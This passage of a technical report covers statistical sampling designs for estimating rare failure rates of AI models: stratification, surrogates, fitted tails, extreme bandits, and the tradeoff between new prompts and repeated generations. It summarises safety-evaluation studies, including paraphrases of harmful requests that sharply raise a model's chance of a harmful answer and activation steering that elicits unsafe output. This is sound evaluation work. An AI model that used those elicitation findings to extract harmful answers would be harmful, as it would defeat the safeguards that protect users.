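At high levels, the heavy stratum's best share of the samples is close to x/(x + 99). An evaluator would hardly oversample this stratum to study moderately severe events, but should draw half the samples from it to study the one-in-a-million level.

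The loss formula from the section on Neyman allocation gives the increase in variance when the split is chosen for the wrong level. If the evaluator uses the best split for x = 10 to estimate the quantile near x = 99, the variance is three times the minimum. The opposite mistake raises the variance at x = 10 by 67%. Averaging the two splits puts 30% of the tests in the heavy stratum and raises the variance by 20% at either level, because the average is equally far from both optimal splits. An evaluator who has to report several quantiles can therefore do reasonably well with one compromise split.

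Even the best split needs many tests. When exceedance probabilities fall as x^(−κ), a quantile's relative error is the exceedance probability's relative error divided by κ. Near x = 99, where the tail is almost x⁻², a 10% error in the quantile corresponds to a 20% error in the probability. Achieving that accuracy takes about 940,000 tests with the equal split and 24 million with proportional allocation.

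### Strata cut by a surrogate

Categories such as "tool use" may separate severe inputs from mild ones only roughly. Stratifying by severity itself would be better. *Stratification as a general variance reduction method for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2017) calls this the natural choice for a very small tail probability, but warns that sampling within such strata may be hard. An evaluator cannot sample within them directly, because a test's severity is unknown until the test has run, but can instead stratify by the predictions of a surrogate that estimates severity with little compute.

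Cannamela and colleagues developed this idea for computer codes that take a long time to run. They assume access to a simplified model that takes almost no time to run. The evaluator runs the simplified model on a great many random inputs and divides the predicted outputs into intervals at chosen quantiles, so each interval is a stratum with a known weight. The slow code then runs only on inputs selected from each stratum. As with Pinterest's risk scores, an inaccurate simplified model reduces precision but causes no bias.

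The best split has the form given above, with each interval's width as its weight. If the surrogate ranked inputs perfectly, the exceedance probability would be one in every stratum above the target quantile and zero in every stratum below it. Those strata would have no variance, so all the tests should go to the stratum containing the quantile. An evaluator with a good surrogate should therefore concentrate on borderline inputs and run few tests on those that almost certainly exceed the level.

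Finding suitable inputs also takes surrogate runs. If the narrowest stratum holds 5% of inputs, the evaluator needs at most about 20 surrogate runs for each full evaluation, on average. If a stratum holds only the top millionth of predictions, finding each input takes an average of a million surrogate runs. That many runs take little compute if the surrogate is a linear formula, but a lot if it is a language model.

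### The two-stage procedure

The split requires the exceedance probabilities at a quantile that the evaluator doesn't yet know. Cannamela and colleagues therefore use a pilot followed by a plug-in rule, as in the previous section, but they first compute a provisional quantile from the pilot's n^γ tests, where γ is between 0 and 1. They then estimate each stratum's exceedance probability at that quantile and use the estimates to set the split. They compute the final quantile from all the tests, including the pilot.

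For large n, the procedure reaches the same variance as the best split chosen in advance. Pooling the pilot with the later tests leaves a small bias in the estimated distribution function, although the paper describes it as unbiased as long as every stratum that needs tests gets a nonzero share. An evaluator could also update the split in batches, as Jourdain and Etoré do for averages, and re-estimate the quantile before each batch.

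They tested the procedure on an artificial function of one normally distributed input. The surrogate was x², and the true function multiplied this by a rapidly oscillating factor. The target was the 95% quantile, 3.66. They repeated each experiment 10,000 times and recorded the standard deviation of the estimates:

| Method | n = 2,000 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 0.33 | 0.83 |
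| Control variate | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Two-stage, two strata | 0.28 | not reported |
| Two-stage, three strata | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Fixed equal split, four strata | not reported | 0.38 |

The control variate method, which uses the surrogate only to reweight a plain random sample, helped little. With three strata, the two-stage procedure lowered the variance by a factor of 7.6 at n = 2,000 and 4.8 at n = 200. But at n = 200, a fixed split with a quarter of the runs in each of four strata did equally well. At n = 100 the two-stage procedure failed because some pilots gave the lowest stratum a share of zero. Cannamela and colleagues recommend a fixed split for samples that small.

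The third stratum helped because the surrogate misses many of the highest outputs. They measure its quality near the quantile by ρ_I, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether the true output exceeds its own 95% quantile and whether the surrogate's prediction exceeds its own. For a general quantile α, the definition of ρ_I implies that the surrogate's top stratum contains a share

A = (1 − α) + α ρ_I

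of all true exceedances. This step is derived here. For an extreme quantile, ρ_I is thus almost exactly the share of severe cases that the surrogate ranks at the top. In the experiment ρ_I was 0.62, so 36% of the exceedances came from the 95% of inputs with lower predictions. A cut at 85% separated the borderline inputs from the clearly mild ones. The procedure then gave 10% of the runs to the mild stratum, 58% to the borderline stratum and 32% to the top one.

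With two or three strata, the position of the boundaries matters a great deal. Etore, Fort and colleagues (2008) show in *On adaptive stratification* that the variance depends on the choice of stratification variable but not on the exact boundaries along it. However, their theorem applies when both the number of strata and the number of tests grow without limit.

### Good, poor and useless surrogates

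The fixed split shows what an evaluator can gain or lose by trusting a surrogate. Suppose the target is the level that a small share δ of inputs exceed. The split divides the surrogate's predictions into four strata, with cuts at the median and at the levels that shares 2δ and δ of the predictions exceed. Each stratum gets a quarter of the runs, so half of the runs go to the top 2δ of predictions.

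If the surrogate is so good that almost no exceedances come from outside the top 2δ, the variance of the estimated exceedance probability is at most 2δ²/n, compared with δ/n for plain sampling. At δ = 0.05, this is at least a tenfold reduction. If the surrogate is useless and the true exceedance probability is the same in every stratum, the variance is Σ W_h²/a_h times that of plain sampling. This factor is 1.66 at δ = 0.05 and approaches 2 as δ shrinks. It cannot exceed 2 because every stratum gets at least half of its proportional share, so the bound for defensive mixtures applies.

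Cannamela and colleagues applied the method to a simulated nuclear reactor accident in which a large pipe break drains the coolant. They wanted to estimate the 95% quantile of the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, using fewer than 250 runs. The simulation has 53 uncertain inputs and takes 20 minutes per run. They used 30 runs to build a linear surrogate and 200 for a stratified sample, and did the stratified part twice. The estimates were 928°C with a standard deviation of 7°C and 929°C with a standard deviation of 10°C.

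A plain sample of 200 runs gave an estimate of 926°C with a standard deviation of 12°C, and a plain sample of 1,000 runs gave 928°C with a standard deviation of 6°C. By these standard deviations, the 200 stratified runs were as precise as between 360 and 735 plain ones. The surrogate explained only 9% of the variation in temperature, which is poor by the usual standard, but its ρ_I was 0.54.

They also fitted a more sophisticated surrogate to 100 runs. It explained 66% of the variation, but its ρ_I was only 0.37. Stratifying with it gave 917°C with a standard deviation of 9°C, which they call a relatively poor and biased result. The drop in ρ_I supports their advice to judge a surrogate near the quantile instead of by its overall fit. The evidence of bias is weaker, because the estimate is only 1.2 standard deviations below the figure from 1,000 runs, and a weak surrogate should increase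 the variance without shifting the average. The low value may be due to chance.

Structural engineers use a related design called *generalized stratified sampling*, which defines strata by an auxiliary variable when no single random input dominates the response. *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis* (2025) applies it to small failure probabilities. *Stochastic Emulation using Generalized Stratified Sampling for Performance-Based Risk Optimization of Structures* (2026) fits a separate surrogate in each stratum and measures errors only above the 90% quantile. Surrogates trained on 1,000 points per stratum did about as well by this measure as those trained on 2,000.

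An alternative to strata is to learn a new input distribution from the surrogate and correct for it by reweighting. In another artificial example from Cannamela and colleagues, with two inputs and 200 runs, this gave a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for strata and 0.52 for plain sampling. But it failed on the one-input function above, because both very high and very low inputs produce large outputs there, and a single bell-shaped distribution can't cover both regions. Strata defined by predicted severity work in both cases, because one stratum can include inputs from anywhere.

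### Tail Stratified Sampling

Without a surrogate, an evaluator can stratify by how unusual an input is. *The tail wags the distribution* (Chakroborty and Shields, 2025) proposes this for engineering systems, which designers usually make safe under all but extreme conditions. Its method, Tail Stratified Sampling, divides the inputs into shells of decreasing probability density. Each shell leaves a fixed fraction p₀ of the remaining probability to the shells outside it. With p₀ = 0.1, the shells have weights 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, all known exactly.

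The evaluator can stop after m shells and ignore everything farther out, which makes the estimate too low by at most the remaining probability, p₀^m. With p₀ = 0.1, six shells keep the bias below 10⁻⁶. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event requires more shells, because a bias of that size could be as large as the probability itself.

Most of the reduction in tests comes from leaving out a central region where the evaluator knows the system never fails. If this region has 99.99% of the probability and half of the inputs outside it lead to failure, the failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵. A hundred tests outside the region estimate it with a relative error of 10%, whereas plain sampling would need two million tests to do the same. The method can work better for rarer failures, provided they occur deep in a tail that the evaluator can identify.

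The assumption of safety has to be correct. If one in 100,000 inputs in the supposedly safe region fails, the true probability in this example is 6 × 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 17% too low, however many tests the evaluator runs outside that region.

For the remaining shells, Chakroborty and Shields compare equal and proportional splits, and say that the condition for the equal split to have lower variance is rarely met in practice. Whether it is met depends on where failures begin. With six shells and p₀ = 0.1, the equal split always has lower variance if the innermost shell contains no failures, because it gives each of the other shells more tests than the proportional split does. If the innermost shell contains even occasional failures, its large weight can give the proportional split the lower variance.

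The method suits bridges and aircraft better than language models. A strong wind is rare and dangerous, but an unusual prompt may be harmless, like the minority-language requests discussed earlier. Chakroborty and Shields warn that in high dimensions the choice of coordinates determines which inputs belong to the tail, and that the right choice depends on the problem. Their estimator has high variance if failures are common among typical inputs.

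### Allocation when the target lies beyond the data

All these methods count scores above the target level, but a limited budget may produce none. The evaluator can then fit a curve to the moderately high scores and extend it to the target. This changes the best allocation of samples across strata, because the estimate now depends on those moderately high scores.

The derivation here assumes a Pareto tail in every stratum, which means that the exceedance probability falls as a power of the level. Let u_h be a threshold fixed in advance, which a score from stratum h exceeds with probability z_h. Above it,

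P_h(x) = z_h (x/u_h)^(−κ_h).

Write p_h for the value of P_h at the target level x. The evaluator estimates z_h by the fraction of scores above the threshold. The usual estimate of κ_h is one divided by the average of ln(Y/u_h) over those scores. Taking logarithms of the fitted curve gives

ln p̂_h = ln ẑ_h − κ̂_h ln(x/u_h).

The variance of ln ẑ_h is about (1 − z_h)/(n_h z_h). About n_h z_h scores exceed the threshold, so the relative variance of κ̂_h is about 1/(n_h z_h). Since κ_h ln(x/u_h) = ln(z_h/p_h), the error in κ̂_h adds ln²(z_h/p_h)/(n_h z_h) to the variance. The two errors are uncorrelated in large samples, so for small relative errors

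Var(p̂_h) ≈ p_h² [1 − z_h + ln²(z_h/p_h)] / (n_h z_h).

Weighting by W_h² and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality as before gives the best split:

n_h proportional to W_h p_h √([1 − z_h + ln²(z_h/p_h)] / z_h).

The same split is best for a fitted quantile, since dividing by the squared density affects every allocation equally.

The rule depends on p_h, whereas the rule for direct counting depends on √p_h. In direct counting, a stratum with rare exceedances has a large relative error because it produces few of them. With a fitted tail, the estimate for each stratum uses the scores above that stratum's own threshold, and a mild stratum can have as many of these as a severe one. If the thresholds in two strata are exceeded with the same probability, their relative errors differ only through the logarithm. The stratum that contributes most to the total then also contributes most of the error.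 Allocating samples in proportion to W_h p_h is therefore close to optimal with a fitted tail, although it gains nothing over simple random sampling when the evaluator counts failures.

Take two strata with weights 0.9 and 0.1, exceedance probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ at the target, and thresholds that 5% of scores exceed in each:

| Method | Share of tests, first stratum | Share of tests, second stratum | Tests for 10% relative error |
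|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | 47% | 53% | 3.0 million |
| Fitted Pareto tail | 13% | 87% | 89,000 |

Fitting the tail cuts the number of tests by a factor of 34 and raises the second stratum's share from 53% to 87%. If an evaluator fits the tail but keeps the split used for direct counting, the estimate's variance is 46% higher than necessary.

### When the tail has the wrong form

The saving depends entirely on the curve continuing in the same way beyond the data. In the earlier example with tails of x⁻⁴ and x⁻², suppose the evaluator doesn't know about the two strata and fits one Pareto tail to the top 5% of all scores. Almost all of these scores come from the lighter tail, so with unlimited data the fitted power is 3.83. Extended to x = 99, the curve gives an exceedance probability of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, but the true probability is 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, about fifty times higher.

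Running more tests shrinks the standard error, but the estimate stays fifty times too low. The variance formula gives a relative standard error of 21% with 100,000 tests and 2% with ten million. The poor fit is only faintly visible in the data. For 100,000 tests, the fitted curve predicts 13 scores above 10, while the true average is 20. Fitting each stratum separately removes the error in this example because each has its own exact Pareto tail, but a stratum that mixes two kinds of behaviour has the same problem.

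Raising the threshold makes the fit depend more on the region near the target but leaves fewer data to fit. If the evaluator in the previous table used the top 0.5% of scores instead of the top 5%, the variance in the second stratum would be four times as large for the same number of tests. Keeping enough tests in each stratum also helps, because the evaluator can then compare the fit with direct counts. A split of 30% and 70%, halfway between the two splits in the table, increases the variance by about 14% for either method.

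### Response length as a severity score

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) provides a real example of how a tail can change shape. The study measures severity by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response and by a repetition score from 0 to 1, which rises as more sequences of two to four tokens recur. It estimates how often responses reach 20,000 tokens or a repetition score of 0.99.

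RareTrap estimates the probability of rare, severe responses without allocating tests to strata. It starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe responses, and uses the cutoff as a threshold. It then makes small random changes to these prompts, accepting only changes whose responses stay above the threshold, until it has 1,000 prompts again. It raises the threshold to the top 10% of the new group and repeats. Each step takes 900 more tests and reaches severities ten times as rare. Multiplying the fractions above each threshold gives the probability of reaching the target severity.

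The intermediate thresholds show the shape of the tail. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of responses exceeded 878 tokens, a hundredth exceeded 1,719 and a thousandth exceeded 8,118. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. A Pareto tail fitted through the first two thresholds, with exponent 3.4, gives a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 150 times lower than the estimate.

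The change was more abrupt for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, an open model from Nvidia. On one set of prompts, a tenth of its responses exceeded 637 tokens, 1% exceeded 1,267 and 0.93% reached 20,000. Nearly every response that passed 1,267 tokens continued to the limit. A Pareto tail fitted through the first two thresholds would underestimate the probability at 20,000 tokens by a factor of nearly 10,000. These comparisons are calculated here from single runs, so the exact factors are uncertain, but random error alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Ordinary answers and runaway ones seem to be different kinds of behaviour, and the lengths of ordinary answers are of little use for predicting how often a model fails to stop.

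The Sonnet estimate took 3,700 tests. Plain sampling with the same budget would produce about one response of 20,000 tokens. If RareTrap's samples were all independent, its relative error would be about 17%, but most are slightly changed versions of earlier prompts, so the actual error is probably larger. Chakroborty and Shields note that methods of this kind can also miss entire failure regions in a single run. Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four cases and compared the averages with plain sampling. The averages fell within plain sampling's 95% intervals. They don't claim that RareTrap is accurate at probabilities much lower than those they checked, and they warn that tied scores, such as responses of identical length, can bias the estimates.

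Several of the behaviours weren't rare. In 16 of the 40 evaluations of open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts reached the target, so the experimenters stopped after those 200. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, reached 20,000 tokens on all 200.

The prompts were very unlike those in ordinary use. A program made them by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small surrogate model. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet. For a given model, changing the surrogate changed the estimates by a factor of up to about sixty. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their probabilities are for comparing models on the same prompts, not for estimating how common the behaviour is in deployment.

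## Searching for failures and for the heaviest tail

The best splits for finding failures, or for identifying the most dangerous category, can be very bad for measuring the overall failure rate.

With n_h tests in stratum h, the expected number of failures found is Σ n_h p_h. Each test in stratum h adds p_h to this total, so the evaluator can expect to find the most failures by drawing every test from the stratum with the highest failure rate p_h, regardless of the deployment weights.

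To see what this costs, merge ordinary use and tool use in the running example into one safe stratum. It has 99% of use and a failure rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The table compares three ways to spend 100,000 tests, where the discovery split keeps 1% of them in the safe stratum as a precaution:

| Split | Safe / sensitive | Expected failures found | Relative error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 99% / 1% | 12 | 29% |
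| Neyman | 81% / 19% | 192 | 14% |
| Discovery | 1% / 99% | 990 | 113% |

The discovery split finds five times as many failures as Neyman allocation, but its relative error is eight times as large. As in the earlier example of an undersampled safe stratum, the evaluator would rarely notice this error, because the computed relative error is usually only 3%. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests in the safe stratum without a failure are compatible with a failure rate there of up to 0.3%, which would put the overall rate at 26 times its true value.

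Identifying the worst stratum can take far fewer tests than either of the other goals. With 500 tests in each of the three original strata, or 1,500 in total, the evaluator expects five failures in the sensitive category, 0.05 in tool use and 0.005 in ordinary use. The sensitive category then has the most failures about 99% of the time.

### The extreme-bandit problem

When tests return a severity score, the most dangerous stratum may be the one that produces the most extreme scores, even if its typical scores are low. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026; first published in 2014) studies how to search for such a source. One motivating example is a network administrator who looks for a compromised computer by its bursts of outgoing connections.

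In an extreme bandit, only the largest result counts. Let X_{h,t} be the result that stratum h would give at step t, and let I_t be the stratum that the rule actually tests. The extreme regret after n tests is

max_h E[max_{t≤n} X_{h,t}] − E[max_{t≤n} X_{I_t,t}].

The first term is the expected largest result for someone who knows the best stratum and runs all n tests there. The second is the expected largest result under the rule.

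Wasted tests cost less here than in an ordinary bandit, where the player wants a high total. Suppose that the exceedance probability in a stratum is close to C x^(−κ) at high levels x, with κ above 1. Carpentier and Valko show that the expected maximum of n results is then about

(nC)^(1/κ) Γ(1 − 1/κ),

where Γ is the gamma function. Halving the number of tests in that stratum divides this by 2^(1/κ). For κ = 2, an evaluator who wastes half the budget on other strata still expects a maximum only 29% lower.

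The problem is interesting only for scores without an upper limit. A pass-or-fail test reaches its maximum at the first failure, and a harm score may be limited to the range 0 to 1. Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky (2021), in *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics*, note that for bounded results, the regret vanishes under any rule that keeps testing every source. Money lost by an agent is a better fit than response length, because a token limit caps the length.

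### ExtremeHunter and its assumptions

Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, ExtremeHunter, forecasts the largest result that each stratum could produce and favours the highest forecast:

1. Run a minimum number of tests, N, in every stratum.
2. Estimate 1/κ and C for each stratum from its high results, and add a margin of error to both.
3. Put these optimistic values into the formula for the expected maximum of n results.
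4. Run the next test in the stratum with the largest value, update its estimates and repeat.

The method assumes that each tail approaches a Pareto tail at a known minimum speed. The probability of exceeding x may differ from C x^(−κ) by at most C′ x^(−κ(1+β)), where a larger β means a faster approach. The evaluator must supply a number b that is no larger than any stratum's β. Carpentier and Valko cite a proof that β can't be estimated reliably from the data, so b has to come from outside knowledge.

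Under these conditions, the regret becomes negligible compared with the best expected maximum. For large n, their ratio is at most of order n^(−b/((b+1)κ*)), where κ* belongs to the heaviest tail. With b = 1 and κ* = 2, this is n^(−1/4), so reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many tests. The minimum N grows like (ln n)^(2(2b+1)/b), multiplied by a constant that depends on the unknown tails. For b = 1 and n = 10,000, the logarithmic term is about 610,000, so the compulsory tests alone exceed the budget unless that constant is tiny.

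Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017), in *Max K-armed bandit*, prove a sharper bound, under which the regret itself falls to zero when b is greater than 1/κ*. They also show that a simpler version, ExtremeETC, has the same guarantee and takes far less computation. In this version, the evaluator stops learning after the first N tests per stratum and runs all the others in the stratum that looks best. Some assumption about the tails is unavoidable, because no rule can guarantee vanishing regret for unbounded results without restrictive assumptions, a result Achab and colleagues cite from Nishihara and colleagues.

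### Comparing tails without fitting them

Bhatt and colleagues' Max-Median algorithm compares strata by their largest results, without fitting a tail. It corrects for the fact that a stratum with more tests has had more chances to produce a large result. If the least-tested stratum has m tests, the algorithm takes the maximum of every possible group of m results within each stratum, then compares strata by the median of those maxima. For a stratum with n_h tests, the result ranked n_h/m from the top is a good approximation of that median. If one stratum has 1,000 tests and the least-tested has 100, this means comparing the tenth-largest result of the first with the largest of the second.

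Max-Median usually tests the stratum with the highest index, but it picks one at random with a small probability that shrinks over time. Bhatt and colleagues prove that its regret vanishes for exponential tails. For power-law tails, the regret vanishes as a fraction of the best expected maximum, and the regret itself vanishes if the best stratum's β exceeds 1/κ*. ExtremeHunter's corresponding guarantee requires every stratum to meet this condition.

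Random exploration can be very rare. When κ* is above 1.25, their theorem covers exploring at step t with probability (1 + t)^(−0.8), which gives about 26 random tests in the first 10,000, or about nine per stratum if there are three. A stratum that produces a disaster once in 1,000 tests would probably look harmless for all 10,000 tests.

*Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) uses a related statistic called the Quantile of Maxima, or QoMax. The evaluator divides a stratum's results into batches of equal size, takes the maximum of each batch and takes a quantile of those maxima, usually the median. A single maximum is unreliable because one lucky result can decide the comparison. With QoMax, the chance of ranking two tails wrongly falls exponentially with the number of batches if the batches are large enough.

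The method assumes only that, above some level, the best stratum's exceedance probability is at least a fixed factor, greater than one, times that of every other stratum. In the simplest version, QoMax-ETC, the evaluator tests all strata equally, computes QoMax for each and runs all remaining tests in the stratum with the highest value. Baudry and colleagues recommend (ln n)² batches of ln n tests per stratum, where n is the total number of tests. With n = 10,000 and three strata, the comparison takes about 85 batches of nine tests per stratum, or 23% of all tests.

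### When the highest mean misleads

Carpentier and Valko compared ExtremeHunter with UCB, a standard bandit rule for finding the source with the highest mean, and with an earlier extreme-bandit rule called ThresholdAscent. They averaged results over 1,000 simulations of up to 10,000 tests each. In the first experiment, three strata had exact Pareto tails with κ equal to 5, 1.1 and 2. The stratum with the heaviest tail also had the highest mean, so UCB did well and found that stratum sooner than ExtremeHunter did.

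In the second experiment, one stratum returned zero 80% of the time and otherwise drew from a Pareto distribution with κ = 1.1. The other two had exact Pareto distributions with κ = 1.5 and κ = 3. The mostly-zero stratum has the heaviest tail, but its mean is only 2.2, compared with 3 for the stratum with κ = 1.5. UCB eventually settled on the wrong stratum, the one with the higher mean. ExtremeHunter performed best, followed by ThresholdAscent and then UCB. ExtremeHunter also outperformed both on recorded network traffic from five laptops.

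The size of UCB's mistake depends on whether we compare mean or median maxima. By the formula above, the expected maximum of 10,000 tests is about 10,500 in the heavy-tailed stratum and about 1,240 in the stratum UCB chooses, a ratio of 8.5. A few very large values dominate these averages. The median maxima, which better reflect a typical evaluation, are about 1,400 and 590, a ratio of 2.4.

A calculation made for this report shows that QoMax's recommended settings can fail on these strata. The heavy-tailed stratum exceeds a given level more often than the stratum with κ = 1.5 only when that level is above 56, which the second stratum exceeds about once in 420 tests. With batches of nine tests, the median maximum is about 2.5 for the heavy-tailed stratum and 5.7 for the other, so QoMax-ETC would almost certainly choose the wrong one. Ranking the strata correctly by the median takes batches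 of at least 290 tests. Baudry and colleagues say that using a high quantile instead can help in difficult cases. It would reduce the required batch size here, but the evaluator would still have to know roughly how rare the dangerous results are.

None of these methods provides an unbiased overall failure rate. They ignore the deployment weights, and a stratum's sample size depends on its results, which causes the bias described in the section on learning the allocation. Baudry and colleagues caution that QoMax is for comparing tails and doesn't generally estimate the expected maximum. But with ExtremeETC or QoMax-ETC, an evaluator can get an unbiased rate from the first stage alone, because the number of tests per stratum in that stage is fixed in advance. In the QoMax example, the first stage has about 780 tests per stratum, too few to estimate a rate near 10⁻⁴.

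### New prompts or repeated generations

A language model can give a different response each time it receives the same prompt, so an evaluator can treat each prompt as a stratum with its own failure probability p_i. The evaluator must then choose between testing a new prompt and generating another response to an old one.

For the average failure rate over a large population of prompts, the new prompt is worth more. Suppose the evaluator draws prompts at random, generates r responses to each and spends n generations in total. Let τ² be the variance of p_i between prompts. One prompt's observed failure fraction has variance τ² + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/r, and there are n/r prompts. Since τ² + E[p_i(1 − p_i)] = p(1 − p), the variance of the overall estimate is

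[p(1 − p) + (r − 1)τ²] / n.

Every repeat beyond the first response adds τ² to the numerator, so r = 1 is best whenever prompts differ. Repeats become worthwhile if new prompts are expensive. When preparing a prompt costs as much as c generations, minimising the variance for a fixed cost gives

r = √(c · E[p_i(1 − p_i)] / τ²).

Repeats are also necessary for learning whether a particular prompt can fail. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, a single response has a 1% chance of being a failure, while a set of 150 responses has a 78% chance of including at least one.

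*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, from September 2026, shows how far these two goals diverge. The experimenters ran 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, through two small models, with five generations per prompt and then a separate run of 150:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 generations | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 generations | 7.54% | 0.63% |
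| Prompts with a failure, 5 generations | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 generations | 1,554 | 290 |

Increasing the number of generations thirtyfold barely changed the average rate, but it doubled the number of failing prompts for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma.

The Qwen figures also allow a rough estimate of τ². A beta distribution fitted to the results of the five-generation run attributes about 63% of the total variance to differences between prompts. It predicts that 26% of prompts would fail at least once in 150 generations, close to the 27% observed. By the variance formula, using five generations per prompt then gives 3.5 times the variance of using the same total number of generations, each on a different prompt. If a new prompt cost as much as 100 generations, about eight generations per prompt would be best.

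Even when the goal is to collect failing prompts, repeating prompts is worthwhile only if new ones are scarce. The five-generation run used 28,470 generations. Running one generation on each of 28,470 different prompts of the same kind would have found about 2,100 failing prompts, more than the 1,554 found with 854,100 generations on the fixed list.

### Choosing which prompts to repeat

After five generations, 4,923 prompts had shown no failure with Qwen, and 790 of them (16.0%) failed in the longer run. To test whether an evaluator could have predicted which ones, the experimenters trained a classifier on the five-generation results, using the wording and meaning of the prompts. They ranked each prompt with a model trained without other prompts of the same intent. In the top tenth of the ranking, 201 of 493 prompts (40.8%) failed, which is 2.54 times the rate for all 4,923. For Gemma the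 ratio was 1.87, based on only 40 failing prompts in the top tenth.

A much simpler rule did nearly as well for Qwen. Ranking each prompt by its similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed gave a 2.40-fold enrichment. With either method, an evaluator who reruns only the top-ranked tenth of prompts misses about three-quarters of the hidden failures.

Some of those failures may be errors by the automated judge. It agreed with a human on 80.0% of 200 responses, and the reported precision and recall imply that it flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the human considered acceptable. The sample contained far more failures than ordinary output, so this false-alarm rate can't apply to the whole study. But even if the judge wrongly flagged only one good response in 1,000, a prompt that never fails would have a 14% chance of at least one flag in 150 generations. The classifier may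 therefore have partly learned which prompts lead to judge errors.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, choose the next prompt with a different goal. They want to know how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a threshold ν, such as 95%. Their method, released in November 2025 and since extended, keeps a beta distribution for each prompt's pass rate. If γ_i is the current probability that prompt i lies below the threshold, the variance of the count is

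Σ γ_i(1 − γ_i).

The next generation goes to the prompt where it is expected to reduce this sum the most. Prompts that are clearly above or below the threshold get few repeats, and borderline ones get many.

Compared with cycling through all prompts, this took 43–44% fewer generations on two agent benchmarks and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers. The agent benchmarks were small, with 15 household tasks and 27 web-search questions. The agent passed 17 of the web-search questions in a single run, but after repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was only six.

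Gains were small on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests on which a pass means that the model refuses. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time, so nearly every prompt needed many repeats to confirm that it was above the threshold. With a uniform prior, being 95% sure that a refusal rate is above 95% takes 58 refusals in a row, but only 13 for a threshold of 80%. Kher and colleagues found savings of 54–84% on the same benchmark with thresholds of 80% or lower. The problem is much worse for rare failures, since a threshold of 99.99% would take about 30,000 clean responses per prompt.

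### The tail risk of a single prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (April 2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random responses per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Judge errors matter even more here, because a false-alarm rate of one per 10,000 responses would flag 63% of prompts that had produced no harmful answers.

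To make such estimates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this unsafe version and reweight the harmful responses to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The evaluator needs access to the model's weights. The comparison left out requests with no harmful response in 10,000, so it doesn't show whether the smallest estimates are accurate.

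They had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request and found that paraphrasing could change the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. An evaluator who repeatedly tested only the original wording would have considered that request safe.

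Per-prompt estimates can still predict the risk from new prompts of the same kind. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of k new prompts has a harm probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)^k. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst case among the rest fairly accurately. Both groups contained paraphrases of the same requests, so this was an easier test than predicting the risk from new topics.

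### One sample for both goals

An evaluator may hope to find many failures and measure their rate with the same tests. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, examine this with DeepSample, a collection of sampling methods for neural networks. They applied seven methods to DistilBERT, a small language model that labelled reviews as positive or negative, and repeated each evaluation 30 times. The methods used the model's confidence, or the entropy of its prediction, to decide which reviews to check. With 200 tests on 50,000 film reviews and confidence as the guide, five of the methods compare as follows:

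| Method | Failures found | Error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 21.9 | among the lowest |
| Gradient-based sampling | 22.9 | among the lowest |
| DeepEST, an adaptive method | 76.4 | slightly higher |
| Unequal-probability sampling | 78.8 | slightly higher |
| Stratified sampling | 79.2 | highest |

DeepEST and unequal-probability sampling found about 3.5 times as many failures as random sampling, and their estimates were only slightly less accurate. Stratified sampling found just as many failures but gave much worse estimates. Asgari and colleagues don't isolate the cause, though too few tests in the stratum of confident predictions would have this effect.

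The count of failures is misleading on SST-2, a smaller dataset, because unequal-probability sampling can select the same sentence repeatedly and each selection counts. Of the 800 tests it selected, 350 were failures, but the dataset has 1,821 sentences and the model misclassifies only about 141 of them. DeepEST, which never selects a sentence twice, found 75. Repeating an input can reveal something new about a model whose answers vary between runs, but not about a classifier that always gives the same input the same label.

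DistilBERT fails on 8% to 11% of these inputs, so the study doesn't show how the methods perform on rare failures, but the two-stratum example gives some idea. Averaging the Neyman and discovery splits in that example puts 41% of the tests in the safe stratum and 59% in the sensitive one. With 100,000 tests, this finds about 590 failures, three times as many as Neyman allocation, but raises the relative error from 14% to 18%.

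## Upper limits when no failure has been seen

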